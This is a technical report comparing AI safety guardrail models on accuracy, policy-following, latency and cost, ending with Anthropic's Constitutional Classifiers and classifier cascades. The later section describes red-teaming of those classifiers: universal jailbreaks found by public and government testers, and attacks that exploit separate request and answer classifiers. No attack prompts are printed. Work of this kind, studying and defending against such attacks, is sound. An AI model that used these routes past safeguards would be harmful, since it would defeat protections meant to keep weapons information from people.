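Mistral's scores for gpt-oss-safeguard on the first two sets are within about a point of OpenAI's own, which is some evidence that Mistral ran its rival's model properly. The last row shows a weakness in Shieldstral, which scored 55.5 on Indonesian prompts, compared with 78.5 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Indonesian is not among the twelve languages Mistral lists for Shieldstral, so deployers should first check that the list includes the languages they need.

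The test of unfamiliar policies has 12 broad classes of harm, divided into 26 groups and 52 narrow categories, with one fixed question for each. Mistral designed this list separately from the training list, which had 11 broad classes and 73 narrow categories. It also used different language models to write the test texts. Ten of the 12 broad classes have a rough counterpart in training, but no narrow category matches one exactly. For example, the training list divides sexual content by how explicit it is, while the test list divides it by consent. Fifteen training categories for hate and harassment correspond to four in the test.

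The policies are therefore new in their wording and boundaries, but the harms are familiar. The test covers weapons, drug dealing, hacking and hate speech, which are in any safety dataset. It has no rule about cheating in games, and none that permits something guards normally flag. A high score shows that a guard can tell one recognised harm from another, but not that it would follow a policy that contradicts its training. In Mistral's comparison, the guards with fixed categories were much worse at telling harms apart, but ShieldGemma 9B, an older guard that also accepts a written policy, came close to Shieldstral or beat it in most of the broad classes.

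Some of the labels are also debatable. In one test pair, a text about physical violence and a text about kidnapping come with the same question: does the text describe "any form of deliberate physical harm"? The kidnapping text is labelled "no" because Mistral's list treats the two categories as separate, but many moderators would answer "yes".

### One message under two policies

Calvi and colleagues argue that the same content can be appropriate in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. The following example, with invented text and logits, shows how one set of weights can produce both verdicts. A user writes, "How do I delete my search history so that my family can't see it?"

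| | Security-research tool | Mental-health service |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | You are reviewing requests to a tool for professional security testers. Flag only clear violations. | You are reviewing messages to a support service for people in distress. Flag borderline cases. |
| Question | Does this message ask for help getting into a device or account without the owner's permission? | Does this message suggest that the user may be hiding a risk to their own safety from people who could help? |
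| Logits for "yes" and "no" | 1 and 5 | 4 and 2 |
| Score | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Verdict at 0.5 | Allowed | Flagged |

The security tool should not flag the message, because people are allowed to clear their own browsers. On the mental-health service, the same words may come from somebody who has been reading about suicide or somebody who has bought a birthday present, so most flags under the second policy could be false alarms. Blocking the message would be a poor response, but having a staff member ask how the user is doing would do little harm even if the flag is wrong.

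With gpt-oss-safeguard, the mental-health service could put more of this into the policy. The policy could define concealment, allow questions about shared computers and presents, and give examples of each. The guard's reasoning would then show which exception it had considered, as far as that reasoning can be trusted.

The results in this example depend on the questions the deployers asked. If both had asked "Is this content unsafe?", the guard would have had to rely largely on the notion of harm it learned in training, and would probably have allowed the message in both places.

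### Whether the guard follows the policy

A guard can accept a new policy and still rely on its built-in judgment. Ponak, announcing ROOST's support for Shieldstral in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, calls this an open question for every guard of this type. A guard may score well because that judgment happens to match the deployer's rules, and then fail where the two differ. In ROOST's own tests, Shieldstral did better with detailed policies than with terse ones.

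*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten general language models and three specialised guards changed their verdicts when an ordinary safety policy was altered. One variant declared any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe, and another declared even neutral mentions of a listed harm unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, following the new policies would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed about 5%. Removing the policy moved their accuracy by no more than about two points, so for ordinary policies the policy text contributed almost nothing.

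When Alloula and colleagues kept the same definitions but asked the models to sort texts into "class 1" and "class 2", with no mention of safety, the models changed more than twice as many verdicts, which shows that misunderstanding was not the main cause. The word "unsafe" apparently makes the models fall back on the boundary they learned in training. A deployer whose policy departs from the usual one could try neutral labels, which are easy to test. The study came out before Shieldstral, whose pairs might make it easier to steer, but nobody has published the same test on it.

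Ordinary accuracy figures hide this failure. Suppose a deployer's policy differs from the common view of harm on 150 of 1,000 test items. A guard that ignores the policy and applies the common view perfectly would still be 85% accurate. The 150 items need a separate score because this guard would get all of them wrong.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) describe a second check. They took texts that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy so that the correct verdict became "safe", and ran the guard again. DynaGuard, a specialised guard with 8 billion parameters that also accepts written policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. They also changed the order of the rules, which should make no difference, and DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Li and colleagues were presenting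 a rival guard and did not test gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral, but any deployer can run both checks on those models in an afternoon.

Long policies cause trouble of another kind. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave gpt-oss-safeguard 1,000 conversations and asked it to list every rule that each one broke. At the first level, a policy had about 16 independent rules. The second level added exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all, and the third rewrote the policy in terms of invented concepts that the policy itself defined. These are the shares of conversations for which the guard's list was exactly right:

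| Guard and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 20B, whole policy at once | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| 20B, one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

Exact matching exaggerates the drop in accuracy. If errors were independent, getting all 29 rules right 2% of the time would mean about 87% accuracy on each rule, down from about 94% at the first level. But 87% is still poor, because only about a fifth of the rules were broken, and a guard that never reported a violation would be right on 78% of them. Some deployers only need to know whether a conversation breaks any rule, which is an easier task, but the benchmark does not measure how often the guard flags a conversation that breaks none.

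Judging one rule at a time restored most of the performance on exceptions, which fits OpenAI's advice to keep policies short and Mistral's advice to put one policy in each question. However, Zhang and colleagues had already organised the relevant context for each rule in this test, which a deployer would have to do by hand. The guard also has to run about 29 times per conversation. A practical compromise is to write each rule and its exceptions as a separate short policy, and to run only the policies a product needs.

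### What an editable policy leaves fixed

Reading the policy at run time removes one of the ways in which a guardrail is static, because a deployer can respond to a new kind of fraud on the day somebody describes it. The policy can also include definitions of terms the guard doesn't know. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 prompts using slang and events from after July 2024, and adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar terms raised the models' F1 by 0.06 on average.

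Changing the policy does not change the weights, so most of the guard's abilities stay as they were at release. A new policy cannot teach Shieldstral Indonesian, for example. Mistral warns that the guard is less reliable on encoded or transliterated text and on very long documents, and a policy that forbids encoded requests is of little use if the guard cannot decode them. The guardrail also adapts only as fast as its deployer notices new kinds of fraud and writes rules for them.

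Editing a policy can also introduce errors. OpenAI's guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which leave it unclear when a rule applies, and says policies should state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. It also reports that adding policies to one input causes small but meaningful losses of accuracy, so a new rule about fraud could make the model less accurate at applying an existing one about threats.

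Shieldstral's score is the probability of "yes", so a deployer who asks "Is this message suitable for children?" and blocks high scores will block the suitable messages. The question's grammar may also affect the score. In Mistral's published code, the question for the monster story lacks a verb, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.531 score is due to the story and how much is due to the garbled question.

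Each edit to the policy produces a different guardrail with error rates that nobody has yet measured. The person making the edit may not think to test it like a software release, because a policy looks like a document. The deployer should number every version of the policy, record that number with each verdict, and rerun the private test set after each edit, including the items that the new wording was not supposed to affect.

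## Single-pass guards and reasoning guards compared on speed

gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral tied on public text benchmarks, but a guard that writes out its reasoning takes longer than one that answers with a single token, and the user often has to wait for it. Several guards published in 2026 write nothing at all. The developer of two of them argues that written reasoning slows a guard down without making ordinary safety checks more accurate.

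### Why written tokens take time

A generative guard first reads the whole input, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for all the tokens at once. It then writes its verdict one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Roughly,

delay = reading time + tokens written × time per token.

An encoder reads the text once, letting every token draw on the tokens both before and after it, and converts the result directly into a score for each label. It writes nothing, so its delay is the reading time alone. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the formula:

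| Guard | Reading time | Tokens written | Time per token | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder | 10 ms | 0 | – | 10 ms |
| Generative guard, one-word verdict | 40 ms | 1 | 15 ms | 55 ms |
| Generative guard, verdict and category | 40 ms | 10 | 15 ms | 190 ms |
| Reasoning guard | 40 ms | 250 | 15 ms | 3,790 ms |

The time per token is hard to reduce, because the GPU normally has to fetch all of the model's parameters from memory to generate each token. A model with 3 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 6 GB. An NVIDIA RTX A6000 can fetch at most 768 GB a second, so each token takes at least 7.8 ms. A server can share each fetch among many requests by handling them in a batch, which lowers the cost per request but doesn't make any single request faster.

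*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser et al., 2026) reports timings for two generative guards, which differ in both model size and output length. On a 64-token input, ShieldGemma 27B took 85 ms because it writes only "yes" or "no", while the much smaller Qwen3Guard 8B took 426 ms because it writes a structured verdict. Lengthening the input to 1,024 tokens added 229 ms to ShieldGemma's delay and 60 ms to Qwen3Guard's, since a larger model takes longer to process each input token.

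### GLiGuard

GLiGuard is an encoder with 300 million parameters that Fastino Labs released in May 2026. Its input is a list of tasks and their possible labels, with a special marker before each label, followed by the text to be judged. For each marker, the encoder produces a set of numbers that reflects both the label and the text, and a small classifier turns each set into a score. In a single pass, GLiGuard judges whether a prompt or response is safe and whether the response is a refusal, and scores 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies. Adding a label makes the input slightly longer but doesn't require the model to generate any text.

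GLiGuard averaged an F1 of 87.7 on five prompt benchmarks, compared with 89.4 for PolyGuard and 88.7 for Qwen3Guard 8B. On four response benchmarks it averaged 82.7, against 84.1 for Qwen3Guard, the best of the group. These are good results for a model less than a twentieth the size of either of the other two.

GLiGuard's rule for flagging prompts inflates its average score on them. The model flags a prompt if its harm classifier finds any category of harm, even when its safe-or-unsafe classifier labels the prompt safe. Zaratiana and colleagues adopted this rule because it raised the average from 87.0 to 87.7. The gain came from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, where false alarms are impossible. On the other three benchmarks, the rule lowered the average from 82.0 to 80.6. A deployer with mostly harmless traffic would probably do better without it.

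Zaratiana and colleagues also examined some of GLiGuard's errors. The model flagged a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hateful, and it missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories. A fast guard can evidently be misled by alarming words, as a keyword filter can.

The speed test used one NVIDIA A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. GLiGuard's median delay was 26 ms for 64-token inputs and 73 ms for 1,024-token inputs, compared with 426 ms and 486 ms for Qwen3Guard 8B. With 256-token inputs in batches of four, GLiGuard handled 133 requests a second and Qwen3Guard handled 8.2. The paper doesn't report the delay for the slowest requests.

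However, the generative guards ran on the general-purpose Transformers library, which is not designed for heavy traffic. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was no faster than the 8-billion one on short inputs, and it stayed at about 2.3 requests a second whether the batch held one request or 16. A smaller model and larger batches should both increase speed, so the software probably limited it.

### Opir

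*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, May 2026) presents a family of four encoders that score labels supplied in the input, much like GLiGuard. The smallest is built on a model with 32 million parameters. Stepanov and Smechov ran the generative guards on vLLM, a program for serving language models. The table shows results for 1,024-token inputs. Half of all requests finished within the p50 delay, and 95% finished within the p95 delay. The F1 here is the mean of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, averaged over 12 test sets and multiplied by 100.

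| Guard | Average F1 | Requests per second | p50 delay | p95 delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 80.6 | 62.2 | 97.6 ms | 98.3 ms |
| Opir-multitask-large | 80.5 | 50.5 | 25.7 ms | 26.1 ms |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 79.0 | 23.5 | 308.6 ms | 309.9 ms |
| WildGuard | 76.5 | 28.8 | 243.0 ms | 243.9 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 74.6 | 65.5 | 91.3 ms | 91.8 ms |
| Opir-edge-multilang | 72.0 | 306.8 | 15.6 ms | 15.7 ms |
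| GLiGuard | 69.1 | 43.0 | 29.0 ms | 30.1 ms |
| Opir-multitask-multilang | 68.6 | 123.7 | 13.3 ms | 14.0 ms |
| Opir-edge | 62.4 | 499.5 | 9.3 ms | 9.5 ms |

The largest Opir model came within 0.2 points of the best generative guard with about a quarter of the delay. Part of its score comes from familiar data, because its training included portions of the Aegis and WildGuard training sets. It remained competitive on the eight test sets outside those two families, averaging 75.8, compared with 78.9 for Nemotron and 75.1 for PolyGuard. Stepanov and Smechov claim that every Opir model is at least ten times faster than Nemotron, but only the smallest is, and it is much less accurate. The other three are between 3.8 and 7.3 times faster.

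The encoders' lead is smaller in this test than in Fastino's. On 1,024 tokens, GLiGuard was 3.1 times faster than Qwen3Guard 8B here and 6.7 times faster there. The delays themselves aren't comparable across the two tests, because Stepanov and Smechov's log doesn't include the hardware or serving settings.

Surprisingly, Qwen3Guard handled more long requests per second than GLiGuard or the largest Opir model, even though it handled only 76 a second on 64-token inputs, compared with 450 and 354 for the other two. This may be because vLLM can store its work on a text and reuse it when the same text comes again. Qwen3Guard's delay rose by less than 3 ms when the input became 16 times longer, which would make sense if the test repeated the same text and vLLM skipped most of the processing. If so, the generative guards would be slower on live traffic, where most messages differ.

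### LeanGuard

GLiGuard and Opir differ from their generative rivals in size, design and training data, so those comparisons can't isolate the effect of generating text. Na (2026) tested this effect more directly in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, published in June 2026. GuardReasoner is a family of open guards that write out their reasoning before each verdict, and its developers published 127,465 training examples with labels and written reasoning. Na used this data to train two versions of the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model, one on the reasoning and labels and the other on the labels alone.

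Averaged over three training runs, the version that reasoned had an F1 of 81.35, and the version that did not had 81.42. Both used the same model and data, so comparing them gives better evidence than comparing finished products. The released GuardReasoner of the same size, which had further training, reached 82.05. On these benchmarks, learning to write out reasoning therefore raised F1 by at most about 0.6 points.

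LeanGuard is an encoder with 395 million parameters that Na trained on the same labels. It averaged 82.90, slightly above the released GuardReasoner models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters (82.05 and 82.50). A window of 512 tokens was enough to match the smaller GuardReasoner because most texts in the benchmarks are short or reveal the harm early. A deployer who checks long documents shouldn't rely on so short a window.

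Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computation than a reasoning guard. The estimate treats each written token as if the model had to read the whole input again, which ordinary serving software avoids by storing its earlier work. For a 500-token input and 100 written tokens, the ratio with stored work is about

(500 + 100) / 500 × 1.24 / 0.395 = 3.8.

The difference in delay is much larger than that, because the 100 tokens have to come one after another.

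Na also had the reasoning guard write its reasoning several times for the same input, and the verdict changed on only 5% of inputs. Na takes this as a sign that the verdict is set before the guard starts writing. But sound reasoning would also produce the same verdict each time, so the comparison of the two Llama versions is stronger evidence.

The paper also tests what happens when the training labels are wrong. Na switched a random share of them and trained LeanGuard again:

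| Share of training labels switched | LeanGuard F1 | T5 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.0 | 80.0 |
| 10% | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| 20% | 81.5 | 77.0 |
| 30% | 80.6 | 75.4 |

T5 is a smaller model that generates its verdict as text, also without reasoning. LeanGuard lost about half as much as T5, which is reassuring for anyone training a guard on imperfect labels. But Na did not retrain a reasoning guard on the switched labels, so it is unknown from this test whether LeanGuard tolerates them better than a reasoning guard would. Random errors are also easier for a model to overcome in training than labellers' real errors, which tend to fall on the same kinds of borderline text.

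This test measured LeanGuard's robustness to wrong labels in its training data. It did not measure adversarial robustness, because nobody tried to get a harmful request past the finished guard. LeanGuard could tolerate many wrong labels and still miss a harmful request that has been simply reworded.

### Scores at zero or one

A threshold is useful only if the guard's scores are spread out, and written reasoning tends to push them to the extremes. In *Reasoning's Razor*, an Apple study, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ran the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter guard with reasoning on and off. Reasoning made the guard more accurate at the default threshold, where it wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless items. When the threshold was raised until at most 1% of harmless items were flagged, the guard caught 40.0% of harmful items without reasoning but only 13.8% with it.

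To find out why, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and read the score. In one example, the probability an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote. The average score across all the false alarms also rose steadily, so wrong verdicts ended up nearly as certain as right ones. This seems to conflict with Na's view that the verdict is settled before the writing begins. Both could be true if reasoning leaves most verdicts unchanged and mainly increases the guard's confidence in them.

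*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), a study of guards for chatbots that handle images, reported an extreme case a month after LeanGuard. It examined a 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner that reads both text and images, and found that 99.8% of the guard's scores were at zero or one. When its false-positive rate was limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

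Suppose, for example, that a guard gives a score of 1 to 80% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, and a score of 0 to everything else. Any threshold between 0 and 1 gives 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, while a threshold above 1 flags nothing. No threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate, because all the flagged items have the same score. The deployer could flag a random tenth of them to bring the false-positive rate down to 1%, but recall would fall to 8%.

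Reading the scores to more decimal places would break some ties, but that would help only if harmful items then tended to rank above harmless ones. Stretching the scale does not improve the ranking. LeanGuard's scores rank items better, with 44.8% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, against 10.1% for the reasoning guard that Na compared it with. It still missed more than half of the harmful items at that setting, which cannot be seen from its average F1 of 82.90.

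Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies on a larger reasoning model. Telling it to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall at a 1% false-positive rate on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, but the model still did better overall with reasoning off. Averaging the scores with reasoning on and off worked better, generally matching or beating the better mode, though they tested this on a different task, spotting answers that a source document doesn't support. Averaging doesn't save time, because the model still has to write the reasoning.

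### ResponseGuard

Na's own guard for text and images, ResponseGuard, has 2 billion parameters and gives one score in a single pass. On an RTX A6000 it took 67.6 ms per verdict, plus 88 ms if there was an image. The reasoning guard generated about 238 tokens and took 10.12 seconds, or roughly 42 ms per token. That is about five times the 8 ms minimum that the card's memory speed allows for a model of this size. Better serving software could therefore probably shrink the 150-fold difference a good deal, but even at 8 ms per token, 238 tokens would take almost two seconds.

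On responses, ResponseGuard averaged an F1 of 77.3 and the reasoning guard 76.6. On prompts, the reasoning guard led 78.7 to 75.9, and most of its advantage came from two datasets that contain images. Na suspects that both guards are limited by how well they perceive images, since the reasoning guard directed only about 6% of its attention to the image when it gave its verdict, but this explanation is untested. The two guards also have different underlying models, so the results don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

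ResponseGuard's scores are spread out enough to identify uncertain cases. When Na set aside the least certain half, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. A deployer could send the uncertain half to a slower guard in a cascade, which would be impossible if nearly every score were zero or one. ResponseGuard is also fast enough to check a streamed answer after each sentence. In a test of this, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones, far too many for most products.

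### Measuring delay and cost

The speed tests above used different GPUs, software and input lengths, so their delays shouldn't be ranked together. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, used more uniform conditions. Artificial Analysis sent each guard 20 warm-up requests and discarded their times, since a system is often slow just after it starts. It then timed the same 450 prompts on every guard, 150 from each of three public test sets, with a mix of labels and lengths. Each measurement covered the guard's whole answer, including any reasoning.

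The downloadable guards all ran on B200-class GPUs with vLLM or similar software. OpenAI's moderation service was available only over the internet, so its time also includes network delay and time spent on OpenAI's own servers. NVIDIA makes both the GPUs and several of the guards, although Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently.

Each guard received one request at a time. That isolates the guard's own speed, but a live guard may receive hundreds of requests a second, and some of them have to queue. Suppose a guard takes 50 ms per request and handles one at a time. If requests arrive at random and the guard is busy for a share u of the time, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of

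u × 50 ms / (2 × (1 − u)).

Each check takes 50 ms. At 10 requests a second, the guard is busy half the time and the average wait before each check is 25 ms. At 18 a second, it is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 225 ms. A test that sends one request at a time would measure 50 ms in both cases because it leaves out the wait. The p50 and p95 delays in the Opir table are so close together because, with no other traffic and inputs of equal length, all requests take about the same time.

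A deployer can't assume that the largest Opir model will achieve its reported p50 delay of 26 ms and its reported rate of 51 requests a second together. At 26 ms each, the model could handle only 39 requests a second if it took them one at a time. The code repository, Knowledgator's *Opir*, includes a command that runs the speed test in batches of 16. If the reported rate comes from such batches, each batch took about 317 ms, and so did every request in it.

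Artificial Analysis recommends reporting throughput and cost as well as delay, but its own comparison covers only delay. The cost of a million requests on one GPU is

price per hour × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × requests per second).

With an invented price of $2 an hour and the speeds from the GLiGuard test at 256 tokens, the costs are:

| Guard | One request at a time | Batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | $16 | $2.20 |
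| Qwen3Guard 8B | $222 | $29 |

These figures assume the GPU is never idle. If it is busy only a quarter of the time, each request costs four times as much. At the same GPU price, a guard that takes 10.12 seconds and handles one request at a time would cost about $5,600 per million requests, though batching would reduce that considerably.

A deployer's own speed test should use the GPU and software it plans to run, the input lengths its users send, and the request rate it expects at its busiest. It should measure latency from the application, so that queues and network time count, and report p95 or p99 along with the median. A check on the user's message can run while the main model starts its answer, which hides some or all of the delay, but the delay from a check on the answer usually can't be hidden that way.

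### Where reasoning may be worth the delay

The benchmarks used for LeanGuard and ResponseGuard mostly test whether a guard can recognise familiar kinds of harm. Na expects reasoning to help more when a decision takes several steps, for example when a policy's rules interact or the guard has to look something up.

Zhang and colleagues' test of long policies supports this. They ran OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort and scored how closely its list of broken rules matched the correct one. The extra effort made little difference when the rules were independent. It raised the score by 5.5 points when the rules had exceptions and conditions, and by 14.5 points when the policy was written in terms of invented concepts. Even then, GPT-5.5 listed exactly the right rules in only 12.9% of conversations at the hardest level. It is also much more capable than the open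 guards, which may gain less from thinking longer.

Two results from smaller models suggest that reasoning helps guards apply changed or unfamiliar policies. When Li and colleagues deleted the rule that a text had broken, Qwen3-4B noticed the change more often with reasoning. gpt-oss-safeguard also beat Shieldstral on unfamiliar policies, but it is nearly seven times larger, so its lead may have little to do with reasoning.

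A guard could save time by reasoning only when necessary. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 4 billion parameters that decides whether to reason about a policy. The guard scored 88.2 on policies supplied at run time, close to the 88.8 of a general model with 26 billion parameters. At almost every stage of training, reasoning corrected more wrong verdicts than it introduced. AdaGuard generates 44 to 93 tokens a second, faster than the larger models in the comparison, but 200 tokens of reasoning would still take two to five seconds.

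Other developers want the benefit of reasoning without having the guard generate text. *CoLaGuard*, the guard in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), learns from written explanations during training but reasons in internal steps at run time. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a similar guard, which beat the reasoning guard it had learned from in two of three tests on familiar datasets and four of six on unfamiliar ones. Those tests use ordinary harm benchmarks, where LeanGuard did well without reasoning, so they don't establish whether internal reasoning would help a guard apply a new policy with exceptions.

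## Anthropic's two-stage Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps the weights of its Constitutional Classifiers private. This report includes them because Anthropic has published figures for resistance to attack, compute use and refusals together. HaloGuard, an open adaptation of the method, has no comparable set of figures. Anthropic's current version is a cascade in which a lightweight classifier checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one.

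### The first system, from January 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence meant to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single method of attack that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

The classifiers' constitution lists harmful topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as school chemistry. A version of Claude without safety training wrote requests and answers on these topics. The team then translated and paraphrased them and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. Training the classifiers without the examples on harmless topics made them much weaker, apparently because they could no longer tell dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry.

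One classifier read the user's input. Another read only Claude's output and predicted, after every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful. If its score crossed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. In an automated test on 10,000 attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 of those cases the user would already have seen harmful text before it stopped the answer. It therefore blocked about 95.5% of the attacks in time.

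Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and people often run their results together.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active people, over 3,000 hours | Thousands of generated prompts |
| Outcome | No universal jailbreak | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
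| Added compute | High, no figure given | 23.7% |

The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack, but it refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. The version with few refusals was tested only with automated methods, so these results don't show that one guard can both withstand prolonged human attack and keep refusals low.

Attackers testing the prototype could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions. Nine of their 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but none did so for all ten. Willison, a software developer, objected that an attack that gets answers to only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

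Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't check the answers. They illustrate this with a simple model in which a novice completes a step 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. They assume, from their best tester's results, that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The chance of completing a step is then

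0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing is about two in a million, compared with 8% using an unguarded model. Over five steps, it is 27% compared with 77%, so Willison's objection is stronger for short processes. The calculation also assumes only one try per step, but a novice who noticed a failure could ask again.

The later version's 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the paper, notes that the increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers affected chemistry more, blocking an extra 3.4% of users' harmless chemistry questions and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a very difficult science test. The 23.7% increase in cost is an estimate based on Anthropic's price list and average message lengths. Inputs averaged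 19,323 tokens and outputs 607, so nearly all of the added cost came from reading inputs.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system that covered chemical weapons, and left the classifiers unchanged for the seven-day test. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on attacks. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

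That is a rare direct observation of a static guard under sustained attack, though the five days don't predict how long it would last in live service. An automated grader gave participants quicker feedback than a real attacker would get. Anthropic would also normally investigate accounts that kept triggering the classifiers, and could update the classifiers once it found a weakness.

### Reading the response with its conversation

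Government testers had more success than the public at breaking the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), teams from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic had given them early prototypes, unprotected models and direct access to the classifiers' scores. One discovery led the company to redesign the system because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

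In their ICLR paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to using separate classifiers for requests and answers. Some exchanges are recognisably harmful only when the two are read together. Attacks that exploited this also made Claude less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The large difference suggests that attackers might find others that reduce accuracy less.

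The solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then, after each batch of response tokens, checks the whole exchange so far. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training. This setup used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model now processed the outputs.

To compare the systems, Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that drew answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. But the counts are small, and if the two designs were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about a quarter of the time.

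### A cheap screen before a costly one

To reduce computation, Anthropic put a smaller exchange classifier before the main one. The first stage escalates suspicious exchanges to the second instead of refusing them, so a false alarm uses extra computation but doesn't affect the user unless the second stage also flags the exchange.

The average cost per request is

first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost.

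Suppose the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per request, the second uses 40, and the first passes 5% of requests to the second. The average is 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 3 units per request, compared with 40 for running the second stage on everything.

A cascade catches a harmful request only if both stages flag it, so

overall recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall on what the first stage escalated.

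If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful requests and the second flags 95% of those, overall recall is 93.1%. Of 1,000 harmful requests, the first stage escalates 980 and the second flags 931. The other 69 get through, including 20 that never reach the second stage. Even a perfect second stage could not catch those 20, so overall recall cannot exceed the first stage's recall.

Lowering the first stage's threshold raises both the maximum recall the two stages can achieve and the compute they use. The figures below are invented and assume the second stage's recall stays at 95%.

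| Share escalated | First-stage recall | Overall recall | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 76.0% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 98% | 93.1% | 3 |
| 20% | 99.5% | 94.5% | 9 |
| No first stage | – | 95.0% | 40 |

Going from 1% to 5% adds a lot of recall for the extra compute, while going from 5% to 20% triples the compute for 1.4 points of recall. A deployer can draw up the same table from a labelled sample, but has to measure the second stage's recall on escalated items only. Its recall on all harmful items may differ, because the requests that the first stage misses may also be unusually hard for the second.

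Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a separate monitor, in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering. Anthropic uses it only for later review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it finds 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If it were the first stage of a cascade, the other 22% of flagged conversations would never reach the more expensive classifier, so the cascade would miss them.

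The false-positive rates of the two stages also multiply, which helps the deployer. If the first stage escalates 5% of harmless requests and the second flags 1% of those, the overall false-positive rate is 0.05%.

Average delay can be misleading, since escalated requests wait for both stages. If the stages take 5 ms and 100 ms, a cascade that escalates 4% of requests has a p95 delay of 5 ms. At 6%, the p95 delay rises to 105 ms, while the average increases by only 2 ms.

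In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. By the formula, the cascade's average compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the large classifier's. The first stage made up 77% of that average, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage model contributed at least as much to that saving as the cascade did.

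### Probes on the main model's activations

With most of the money going on the first stage, the obvious next step was a cheaper one. While Claude processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations at the current token, W for the weights, b for a constant and σ for the same function as in Chen's formula. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

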